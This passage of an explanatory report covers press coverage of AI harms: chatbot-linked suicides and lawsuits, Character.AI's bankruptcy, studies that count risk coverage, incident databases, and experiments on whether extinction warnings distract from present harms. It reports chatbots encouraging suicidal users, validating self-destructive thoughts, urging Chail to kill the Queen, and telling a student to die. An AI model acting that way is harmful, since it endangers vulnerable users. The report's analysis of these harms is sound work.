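| Belgium | March 2023 | Anonymous adult, died | A newspaper's extracts | Chai | A working group on the AI Act |
| Chail | 2023 | Named adult, convicted | Messages cited in court | Luka (Replika) | A sentence for Chail, no chatbot law |
| Setzer | October 2024 | Named child, died | A civil complaint | Character.AI and Google | State investigations, two state laws, a settlement |
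| Gemini | November 2024 | Named adult, unhurt | A full transcript | Google | A statement from Google |
| Raine | August 2025 | Named child, died | A civil complaint | OpenAI | A Senate hearing, parental controls, more suits |

Company size is a poor explanation for why some incidents led to laws. Google's chatbot told a named student to die, and no law followed. Character.AI had about 70 employees when a new chief executive took over in 2025, according to CNN, though it also had a billion-dollar valuation and Google as a co-defendant. Court evidence was not enough to bring about a law either. Chail's messages were as startling as anything in the later complaints, but he was the defendant, and nobody was asking the court to hold Replika responsible.

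The dates fit the lawsuits best. Setzer's death had no public effect for eight months, until his mother sued. New York enacted its law seven months after she sued, and California's bill was before the legislature by January 2025. Both efforts began before the Raines sued, so their case cannot have prompted either, though it probably helped California's bill pass. Their case did not start the federal interest either. Reuters had reported in mid-August that Meta's internal rules allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about children's safety on 25 August, the day before the Raines sued.

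A civil suit also puts a name, a transcript and a defendant on the public record, and each ruling gives reporters a new event to cover. Legislators can then call on the parent who sued. Garcia campaigned for California's bill, which Claire could hardly have done for Michel's amendments without giving up the anonymity that protected her children.

It is uncertain whether the victims also had to be children. New York's law covers everyone, which counts against the idea that legislators cared only about the young. But both cases that preceded the state laws' passage involved teenagers, and suits like the one from Gordon's family came too late to show whether an adult's death would have been enough. American lawyers and politicians had also spent years fighting social media companies over children. Garcia's lawyers came from that fight and could use the same argument. Chatbots had meanwhile become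 part of teenagers' lives. The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* cites a 2025 survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion. The Belgian case might have had more effect if it had happened in 2025 instead of 2023.

Geography probably mattered too, because Michel could only propose amendments to a law that 27 countries were already negotiating, while an American state could pass a short law on one product. European researchers have continued to ask for something similar. Maastricht University's *Virtual companions, real responsibility* describes an article in *Nature Human Behaviour* that calls for legal guardrails on "AI characters".

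### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice reprinted in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Reporters explained the failure in different ways. CNN, in its headline, linked it to the lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. CBS News, in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, followed the chief executive, who blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" in a statement. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, presented the company as an early casualty of an AI bubble.

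The company's figures support Koebler. In 2025 it spent $10 million a month on computing, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to a summary of the filings in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It would have lost money even if nobody had sued. Legal costs added to the losses, and its decision in late 2025 to stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations may have too. But only about a tenth of its American accounts belonged to people who had declared an age under 18, so their departure cannot explain the gap between spending and revenue unless many more had lied about their age.

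*Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a notice in which state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that Character.AI had probably classed much of its data on children as adults' data. Several states had begun investigating the company after Garcia sued over the Setzer case, and their talks with it were still unresolved when it went bankrupt. Kentucky had sued it in January 2026. The states wanted any buyer to verify ages properly, and warned that a new owner could reverse the company's voluntary restriction on minors.

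In early December, Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that no accounts of under-18s will pass to the buyer, but Character.ai can exclude only the accounts it knows belong to under-18s. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

### What is known about cause and frequency

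The World Health Organization and others advise journalists not to describe methods of suicide or attribute a death to a single cause, and to say where people can get help. Belga printed the number of Belgium's suicide line, 1813, and KQED printed the American one, 988. The advice about causes is harder to follow when reporting on a lawsuit, because a family that sues has to allege that the company caused the death, and the complaint will contain the messages that best support the allegation. Even an accurate summary of the complaint will reflect one side's selection of messages.

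The number of known cases cannot show how dangerous chatbots are. About 720,000 people a year die by suicide worldwide, and by late 2025 roughly a tenth of the world's population used ChatGPT every week. If users died by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, there would be tens of thousands of such deaths among them each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. A few dozen lawsuits therefore do not show whether ChatGPT raises the rate. Even a 1% increase among users would mean hundreds more deaths a year, most of which would never reach a court or a newspaper.

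In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate measures how many distressed people use ChatGPT, though some headlines made it sound like a count of people ChatGPT had harmed. Some of those users may have been better off for using it. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, about 3% said that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The students were judging its effect on themselves, and there was no comparison group, so their reports are roughly as strong as evidence as Claire's belief that Eliza was to blame.

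There is better evidence about what chatbots say than about how it affects users. In a study published on the day the Raines sued, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude avoided directly answering the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous, but all three chatbots were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. The researchers asked each question on its own, whereas the deaths in the lawsuits followed weeks or months of conversation. OpenAI says its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations.

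It is also plausible that chatbots contribute to suicides by validating what users say. Psychiatric Times (2025), in a review of reported harms, advised against chatbots for suicidal patients because their strong tendency to validate can reinforce self-destructive thoughts. The review collected bad outcomes, so it cannot show how often they occur, but its description fits Pierre's conversations well, and training models on users' approval is an obvious way to produce that tendency by accident. To learn how often it contributes to a death, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use chatbots heavily, probably by linking companies' logs to health records. No company appears to have published such a study.

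## What the coverage of 2022 to 2024 contained, by count

The best-known AI stories of these years, such as Kevin Roose's evening with Sydney and the death of Sewell Setzer, are a poor guide to what people usually read. Several research teams have counted the coverage. Some describe growing alarm, while others found that news organisations focused mostly on jobs, privacy and business. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team chose to count.

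### Before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 free, heavily visited English-language news sites in the United States, Britain and India, covering the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after it. The average rose from 132 articles a month to 842. (Their abstract calls this a tenfold increase, but the figures show a little over sixfold.)

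The researchers ran the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI through software that labels the kinds of situation a sentence describes. For example, it labels a sentence asking why artists are warning against AI images as a warning, with the artists as the speaker. The researchers selected 19 labels connected with danger, including fear, theft and weapons. The share of articles with at least one of these labels rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. That is a modest change in tone, but the 18 sites were also publishing many more articles, so the number with such a label rose from about 50 a month to nearly 380. Warnings grew most, tripling as a share of all labels.

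Two coders then read 400 of the sentences with danger labels, half from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. In the remaining sentences, AI was a remedy for some other danger, or the sentence took no clear side. The percentages for both coders are shares of sentences that already contained language about danger, not of all sentences about AI.

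Much of the increase came from specific abuses, such as AI-assisted fraud. The share of vague or very broad threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one coder's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

About 1.9% of articles in both halves of the year mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, though the number of such articles rose from 15 to 100. This is weak evidence against the distraction hypothesis, at least as a description of what news sites published, because articles about AGI and articles about fraud increased together. The evidence is weak because an article can warn of extinction without mentioning AGI. The collection also ended on 31 May 2023, a day after the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement, so it includes coverage of the pause letter but almost none of the statement.

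Sentences that described AI as thinking or speaking fell from 3.22% of the total to 2.33%, although their number rose from 190 to 1,011. This drop seems to contradict the complaints about human-like language in the Sydney stories, but more than a fifth of the 190 earlier sentences repeated a single 2022 cliché about what a picture generator "thinks" a celebrity will look like at 60. The search also counted only sentences in which the word "AI" was the subject of the verb, so it would have missed a sentence about what Sydney wanted.

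### British headlines

The share of alarming coverage was highest in headlines. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, sorted 671 headlines that British news outlets published between January and May 2023. The monthly number rose from 38 to 195. They classed 37% of the headlines as "impending danger", 26% as neutral explanation, 13% as descriptions of something useful that AI could do, and 11% as reports of mistakes or failures that had already happened.

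That 11% is the closest figure in these studies to a count of chatbot mishaps. It includes Brian Hood's threat to sue OpenAI and the fall in Google's share price after Bard's mistake about the telescope. In the months when Sydney, the ChatGPT leak and Hood's complaint were in the news, British headline writers warned of future trouble about three times as often as they reported a failure.

The danger category was very broad, however, covering both Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation" and a *Daily Mail* headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk. The 37% is therefore a poor measure of how often newspapers predicted human extinction. The sorting was also slightly inconsistent. Roe and Perkins report that *The Times* had no headlines in the failures group, yet one of their three examples of that group comes from *The Times*. Editors also write headlines to attract attention, so a frightening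 headline may accompany a sober article.

### Which dangers the articles described

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied whole articles over a much longer period, from January 2022 to October 2024. They searched an index of world news for 41 terms related to AI. Paywalls and dead links kept them from downloading about three-quarters of the articles they wanted, which left 42,853 in English. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the articles that reported effects of AI and to summarise each harmful effect in one sentence. This produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles in 27 countries, which GPT-4o then sorted into categories.

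| Category | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, deception, interference in elections |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy breaches, discrimination, copyright infringement |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Harm to mental health, over-reliance on AI, loss of human contact |
| Content safety | 8.29% | Sexual deepfakes, hate speech, weapons instructions |
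| Existential | 7.24% | Human extinction, loss of control over AI |
| Environmental | 1.86% | Energy and water use, mining for hardware |

An article could fall into several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Economic harm appeared in about a quarter of the articles, more than three times as many as existential risk. The researchers filed the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, whom a chatbot encouraged to kill the Queen, under content safety because they treated the chatbot's messages as violent material. Someone more interested in Chail's attachment to the chatbot could have called the case a cognitive risk.

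Existential risk accounted for 7.24% of the articles that described some harm, but less than 3% of all the AI articles the team downloaded. The lower figure is close to the 1.9% of articles in Ryazanov's collection that mentioned AGI. Allaham and his co-authors concluded that the press was more concerned with present, tangible risks than with the dangers of superintelligence that public figures emphasised.

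Their conclusion depends on how well GPT-4o sorted the summaries. To test it, two of the researchers first sorted 1,060 summaries by hand. They measured the model's agreement with them by an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4o averaged 0.60, where a perfect score is 1. The team therefore reported only the six categories where recall was at least 0.7 and dropped others, such as concentration of power, on which the model did badly.

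The model did much better than its average on existential risk, with a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.84. It found nearly all the true cases, but about a quarter of the summaries it labeled existential did not belong in the category. If it made errors at the same rate throughout, the true share would be nearer 6% than 7%, though this correction is rough because the test included only 38 existential summaries. The printed instructions to GPT-4o define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because of a copying error. The model seems to have used the label and ignored the definition.

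Allaham and colleagues started with a classification that other researchers had built from eight government policies and 16 company policies. It didn't cover many of the harms in the news, so they had to add 16 categories, including existential risk and mental and emotional harm. People on opposite sides of the dispute over AI risk had each complained that their subject was neglected, and this evidence suggests that the policy documents had neglected both. Part of the gap may come from labelling, since anyone who condenses 24 policies into a list has to decide which subjects get their own heading.

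Because the study combines 34 months of coverage, it can't show whether existential risk briefly dominated the news in the spring of 2023. It also ends in the month that Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, so the 14.2% for cognitive risks includes very little of the reporting on chatbots and suicide that began with her lawsuit.

### Differences between countries and political camps

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same three researchers, compared coverage in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, using 12,385 articles. It used seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier classifications. GPT-4o did far better this time, with an F1 of 0.90 on 300 test summaries.

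Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Deliberate misuse, which includes disinformation and cyberattacks, ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia. Human–computer interaction was the smallest category in every country, with a high of 10.8% in Britain. It covers over-reliance on AI and unsafe use of it, and would include most stories about companion chatbots.

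The seven categories produced the better score, but none of them covers extinction separately. Extinction is grouped with ordinary malfunctions under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". About a fifth of American articles fell into that category, but this figure doesn't separate articles about a chatbot that gave a wrong answer from articles about the end of civilisation.

Left-wing and right-wing American outlets reported different problems under the same categories. The team divided 69 outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Discrimination and offensive content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9% of those from left-wing ones. The examples help explain the difference. Right-wing outlets complained about Gemini's pictures of America's founding fathers and about bias against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported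 on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a face-recognition error. Under system safety, left-wing outlets wrote about safeguards that were easy to break, and right-wing outlets wrote about the annihilation of humankind. Entman's elements of a frame, particularly the culprit and the remedy, differ within each pair, but the team counted both as the same risk.

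In the 27-country study, right-wing outlets also mentioned existential risk more often than left-wing ones, by 9.1% to 6.8%. The much higher figure for right-wing outlets in Australia and New Zealand, 23.1%, is unreliable because it comes from so few articles. Roe and Perkins found few political differences among British headlines, perhaps partly because their sample ended nine months before the argument over Gemini's images.

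Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, found that opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers put growing emphasis on concrete AI risks from 2022 onwards. They searched issues from 2000 to October 2023 and identified 318 opinion pieces that mentioned AI, of which 74 were really about it. They recorded whether each piece's core argument concerned a concrete risk, a hypothetical or existential risk, or no risk. Academics wrote 31 of the pieces, company representatives 15 and politicians 14.

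That result is surprising, because Sweden's best-known voices on AI include Max Tegmark, who helped start the pause letter, and Olle Häggström, who also takes the extinction risk seriously. But the 74 pieces span more than two decades, so most years have very few. Three coders split the pieces, apparently with only one person reading each, and deciding whether a risk is concrete or hypothetical takes judgement.

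South Korean coverage of generative AI was mainly about business. In *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, Kim and Jung (2025) analysed 56,468 articles on the country's largest news portal from January 2023 to June 2024, and 68,393 of the most popular reader comments. Software grouped the articles' sentences by vocabulary. The largest groups concerned companies adopting the technology, robots, the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, and the stock market. The largest group of comments was about short selling, which is betting that a share price will fall.

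Kim and Jung also compared the vocabulary of each group with definitions of 22 risks. Cybersecurity ranked first in the news, while misuse ranked first in the comments and job losses fourth. The South Korean government's guidelines gave most weight to leaks of sensitive information, such as Samsung's in 2023, but this risk was not among the top five in the news.

These rankings are fragile. The top two risks in the news scored 0.576 and 0.558 on a scale where 1 means identical vocabulary. Similar vocabulary doesn't show that a writer was worried. Extinction was not among the 22 risks, so the method could not have found it. One commenter who feared that machines would enslave humanity, as in the film *Terminator*, was placed in the group about cryptocurrency losses.

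### Why some counts look alarming

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 64% or 67.5% | Sentences that present AI as the danger, among those after ChatGPT's release that already mention danger | Ryazanov and colleagues |
| 37% | British headlines about AI that warn of trouble to come, including job losses | Roe and Perkins |
| 7.24% | Articles that mention existential risk, among those that describe harm from AI | Allaham and colleagues |
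| 1.9% | Articles about AI that mention AGI | Ryazanov and colleagues |

All four figures can be right at once. A newspaper could run a frightening headline over an article about office jobs, quote somebody's warning about unspecified "risks", and never mention extinction. Roe and Perkins would count the headline as alarm, while Allaham and his co-authors would count the text as a societal risk.

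Ryazanov's team left out subscription sites, mainly because their articles are hard to collect, and Allaham's team could not get past most paywalls, so both collections lean towards free sites. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined 208 articles from three subscription papers, the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They found a cautious tone, with benefits dominant in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. More articles expressed disappointment with AI than grand hopes for it, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. But the articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, ending less than three weeks after the LaMDA story broke, so the study provides a baseline for the later coverage and can't be evidence that these papers' coverage stayed calm after ChatGPT.

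Search terms also affect the results. Kim and Jung searched for "generative AI", the industry's own name for its product, which probably skews their sample toward business pages. Allaham's 41 terms included "virtual reality" and "driverless car", so those results describe news about AI in a loose sense, including much that wasn't about chatbots.

The counts support the 2023 critics' claim that coverage became more fearful, and much of that fear was too vague to act on. But extinction never took up most of the coverage, and the near-term harms that critics accused the press of ignoring appeared far more often. Extinction may still have had more influence than its share of coverage suggests, since one *TIME* cover can matter more than a hundred short items about email fraud, and none of these studies weights articles by readership.

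### How newsrooms produced this mixture

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University interviewed journalists and academics about six months after ChatGPT's release for *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. The article dates the real surge in online coverage to January and February 2023, when BuzzFeed announced that it would use the technology to produce content and Microsoft and Google presented their chatbots. On American television, business channels covered ChatGPT more than general cable news channels did, and CNBC covered it most.

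Paris Martineau, a reporter at The Information, blamed "breathless" coverage on the state of the news industry. Advertising revenue had collapsed, newsrooms had shrunk, and the survivors covered every possible angle on popular subjects because they needed visitors from search engines. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, thought coverage tended to follow what companies said their technology would do. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society suggested that there was so much coverage partly because chatbots threatened to change journalists' own work.

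These are opinions from people who know the trade, and nobody tested them against newsrooms with more money, but they fit the counts. A reporter with an hour to fill a page can rewrite a product announcement or quote a famous person's warning without learning how a chatbot works. Lack of time could explain both the business stories that dominated in Korea and the unspecified threats that doubled on the free sites.

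Nicholas Diakopoulos, a communication scholar at Northwestern University, complained to the Tow Center about the "Hollywood-ification" of the public's understanding of AI. He later co-wrote both of the Allaham studies, which found relatively little Hollywood-style content in the articles. His complaint may have described the headlines of early 2023, or the stories people remembered, more accurately than the coverage as a whole.

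In the baseline study of the three American papers, 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion mainly presented benefits, compared with 12% of articles that quoted nobody with such a stake. Vicsek and colleagues counted university researchers as interested parties if they were developing the product, which is sensible because an inventor on a public salary also wants the invention to succeed. Politicians and activists appeared mostly in critical articles, although only eight articles cited an activist. This pattern is what one would expect if the first person a reporter calls has a large effect on the frame, but it doesn't prove that sources determined the tone, because a reporter who already has a critical story in mind will look for critics.

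### How news stories become incident data

Press coverage also feeds the databases that researchers and officials consult to see how often AI goes wrong. Anyone can submit news reports to the AI Incident Database, whose editors group reports of the same event into one incident and classify it. The OECD's monitor also works from news reports but relies much more on software, which is why it could describe the Copilot episode in three different ways within five days. Both depend on the press because there is little else to use. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the few existing legal duties to report AI incidents are narrow and don't require publication.

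An event becomes a data point only if somebody notices the harm, a journalist finds it newsworthy, and a volunteer or a program picks up the story. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the AI Incident Database, and almost all of those that do come from reports in English. Journalists favour surprising and controversial events, so a chatbot that swears at a customer is more likely to be recorded than a hiring program that slightly lowers thousands of women's scores.

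Incidents involving well-known companies are probably also more likely to be recorded. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that Tesla and Facebook were the most frequent deployers of AI in the database, with 39 and 36 incidents, about 6% each. Both companies are famous and operate AI on a vast scale, and the table doesn't show how much each factor contributed to their counts. The people who submit and review incidents also have their own biases and may classify the same harm differently.

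Editors can't fill gaps in the original reporting. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about causes, severity and the technology involved is unavoidable. For instance, an editor who relied on an early article that named ChatGPT in the Belgian case would have recorded the wrong product. The number of reports attached to an incident is also a poor measure of the attention it received, because one volunteer often submits most of them.

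The greatest danger is in reading a rising total as a rising risk. Mengesha and colleagues, who include Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database, point out that a raw count mixes three quantities, and their relation is roughly:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that get recorded

Suppose use of a chatbot doubles, each conversation becomes half as likely to cause harm, and reporters become three times as likely to cover a case. Recorded incidents triple, even though the product has become safer. Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating use and harm separately and comparing their growth between two periods. If harm grows faster than use, the product is becoming more dangerous, and if the evidence is too thin to tell, analysts should say so. Comparing periods also removes some bias, but only if the bias is the same in both periods, which it hardly was while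 AI coverage was growing sixfold.

The worked example covers conversations in which Americans seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. The AI Incident Database contained two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six described individual people, three reported safety tests in which researchers had drawn out dangerous replies, and three combined many cases into one account. The team's software estimated that the entries represented two harmful conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Most of that increase probably comes from the combined accounts, one of which used OpenAI's estimate of how many users appeared to be in distress, a figure that does not count harmful replies.

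## Whether one kind of risk news reduced concern about the other

Extinction warnings and stories about present harm both multiplied after ChatGPT's release, so article counts can't show whether reading about one made people care less about the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* by showing people one kind of news and then asking them about both kinds of risk.

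### Three experiments with headlines

The experiments took place in February, May and June 2024, with participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, so the total was 10,800 people.

Each study had a control group that read nothing and three groups that each read five headlines with short opening texts. The first group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, the second's about its immediate dangers, and the third's about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that tone and political slant would not vary between groups.

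Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Study 1 asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question might mix up likelihood and impact, so Study 2 asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. Study 3 asked all three questions.

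The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The same headlines mostly didn't lower people's ratings of immediate risks, contrary to what the distraction hypothesis predicts.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
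| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will fall below 0.05 by chance, so they adjusted the values upwards. After the adjustment, the only clear effect in the table is the first one, where extinction headlines made people slightly more worried about immediate harm.

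The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the awkward result. It misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance by only 0.001, which is no reason to ignore it. Study 3 gives a better reason for doubt. It was larger, and its participants rated every statement, while those in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. It estimated a rise of 0.11, and the P value implies a margin of error from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as Study 2's. Half of Study 2's participants were British, so the discrepancy might reflect a difference between the two countries, but it might also be due to chance.

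A small fall in concern is still possible, and the paper's title makes a stronger claim than its results section, which reports only that there was no "consistent evidence" of distraction. The impact scale is also questionable, because participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about the same as that of immediate ones. Few people can believe that losing control of civilisation would matter no more than biased software. Many probably let their doubts about whether a catastrophe would happen affect their rating of how bad it would be.

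### What five headlines cannot show

The participants, including the control group, had already lived through the extinction coverage of 2023 when they joined the experiments, so five more headlines may have added little. If that coverage had already distracted people from other AI risks, it would have affected all four groups, and comparing them would not have revealed the effect. A single sitting also can't show what happens to someone who reads such stories every week for years.

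A second limitation, which matters more for the dispute, is that these experiments directed everyone's attention to immediate risks by asking about them, while the distraction hypothesis is about scarce attention. The questionnaire would remind a person who had stopped thinking about biased hiring software that it was a risk. The scales also let people give every danger the top score, whereas an editor has one front page and a legislative committee has a limited number of hearings. Studies 1 and 2 did force a choice by asking participants to rank risks, but the article tests the distraction hypothesis using the three ratings.

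The experiments are therefore good evidence against one version of the hypothesis, that a reader's worry about extinction displaces worry about present harm. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, also separates this version from questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which it says the findings leave open.

Critics in 2023 were mainly worried about institutions, and *Nature*'s editors thought doomsday talk also encouraged investment in AI. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the money and made people worry about extinction. Although one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, their point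 about ChatGPT is sound. It complicates every attempt to study the question outside a laboratory.

### Searches, followers and grants

In late 2023 an AI governance specialist, who admitted to being closer to the people worried about extinction, looked for signs that the warnings that spring had drawn interest or money away from their critics. Google searches for most of the critics and their organisations stayed about the same or increased during and after the warnings.

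To go beyond before-and-after comparisons, the analysis used search data from January 2022 onwards and a simple causal model. General interest in AI affects both interest in extinction risk and interest in a second topic, such as copyright. Interest in extinction may then have its own effect on the second topic. In effect, this means estimating

interest in topic = a + b × interest in extinction risk + c × interest in AI + other causes

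where b is the effect in question. A negative b would support the distraction hypothesis. With everything measured in standard deviations (a unit based on how much each series usually varies), b was −0.3 for copyright, +0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, and +0.4 for Emily Bender. For most topics it was too close to zero to tell. The phrase "AI ethics" had a small negative effect of −0.1, with a margin of error that just excluded zero.

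The "other causes" of interest in extinction were clearly related to the other causes of interest in the second topic, so these numbers can't be taken at face value. The pause letter cited Bender's work and she publicly attacked the letter, so a single event led people to search for both. Searches for a critic's name also measure interest in the quarrel as well as in the harms the critic writes about. Someone who looked up Bender in April 2023 may have learned nothing about wrongful arrests. The term "copyright" also covers far more than AI.

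Follower counts have the same weakness. Critics of the extinction warnings gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after that spring as they had before it, and Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Bender each had a sudden jump.

Grants are more informative because they pay for work. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Alex Hanna works, rose from about $0.33 million a year to $0.55 million. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so the August awards may reflect decisions made before the warnings. Nobody can know what the foundations would have given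 if extinction had not been mentioned. Still, the critics' funding did not collapse, and the publicity may even have helped them raise money.

### Dutch readers and LessWrong writers

A Dutch study followed the same people through most of 2023. For *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from Dutch newspapers and news sites, published between January and October. They also surveyed a panel four times in that period about ChatGPT, starting with 1,212 usable respondents and ending with 750. To link the two, they estimated what each person had probably read:

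exposure = sum over outlets of (days a week the person uses the outlet × its articles about ChatGPT in the past four weeks × their average tone)

One analysis looked at how much of this news people got, leaving out its tone. People who got more were more likely to learn that ChatGPT existed. Among those who hadn't yet heard of it, the statistical model predicts that 45% of people with low exposure would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 54% of people with high exposure. The tone of the news had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse.

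This fits older research on agenda setting, which found that the press influences which topics people think about more than what they think of them. It counts against the assumption that frightening coverage made the public frightened. On a scale where 1 is "worse" and 7 is "better", the average answer fell from 3.58 in January and February to 3.32 in March and April, when the pause letter and Italy's order were in the news, and was back at 3.59 by the autumn. The dip is only suggestive, because each survey asked everyone who had heard of ChatGPT by then, and that group kept growing.

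Dubèl and colleagues relied on people's own reports of what they usually read, and used software to translate each sentence into English and judge its tone. These rough measures could easily hide a modest effect. The study also didn't separate extinction from other dangers, so it tests only whether news changed attitudes at all, which is a premise of the distraction hypothesis.

The forum LessWrong is a good place to check whether concern about extinction distracted people from other AI risks. Researchers sorted 884 of its posts on AI risk, from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after, into abstract risks, such as a superintelligence with the wrong goals, and tangible ones, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware. After the release, the tangible share rose from 28.5% to 39.5%. GPT-4's release had a smaller effect in the same direction. Most people who posted wrote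 about both kinds of risk, so the shift wasn't caused by newcomers with different interests replacing old members.

The method probably exaggerated the change. Software compared each post with 32 example sentences of each kind, and one of the tangible examples was about jailbreaking ChatGPT. Hardly any post from before ChatGPT's release could have resembled it closely. The tangible examples also dealt largely with misuse, including help with weapons, and included little about privacy or discrimination. The result does show that people preoccupied with extinction paid attention to the faults of an existing product once there was one to examine, but not that they took up their critics' causes.

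### Whether mishap stories changed concern about catastrophe

There is much less evidence on whether news of chatbot mishaps reduced concern about catastrophe. Stories about Sydney or a parcel company's chatbot that swore could have made catastrophe seem more plausible, by showing that companies didn't control their products, or could have made it seem sillier.

Hoes and Gilardi's data could be used to test whether news about immediate risks reduced concern about existential risk, because one of their groups read only about immediate risks. Their article plots that group's ratings of existential risk, but its regressions cover only the effects of the existential headlines. The data are public, so someone could quickly run the missing comparison. It would only test the effect of general news about bias and misinformation, however, and a story in which a chatbot threatens a named student might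 have a different effect.

Research on other subjects gives some reason to expect little effect. Scholars of framing distinguish episodic stories, which cover one person or event, from thematic ones, which cover a wider pattern. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a paper on using AI to make policy risks feel personal, cites earlier findings that heavily episodic stories may not change people's attitudes to the system behind the event. Most chatbot mishaps reached the public as episodes. A reader could be appalled by what happened to Sewell Setzer and blame Character.AI without forming a view about AI in general, let alone human extinction.

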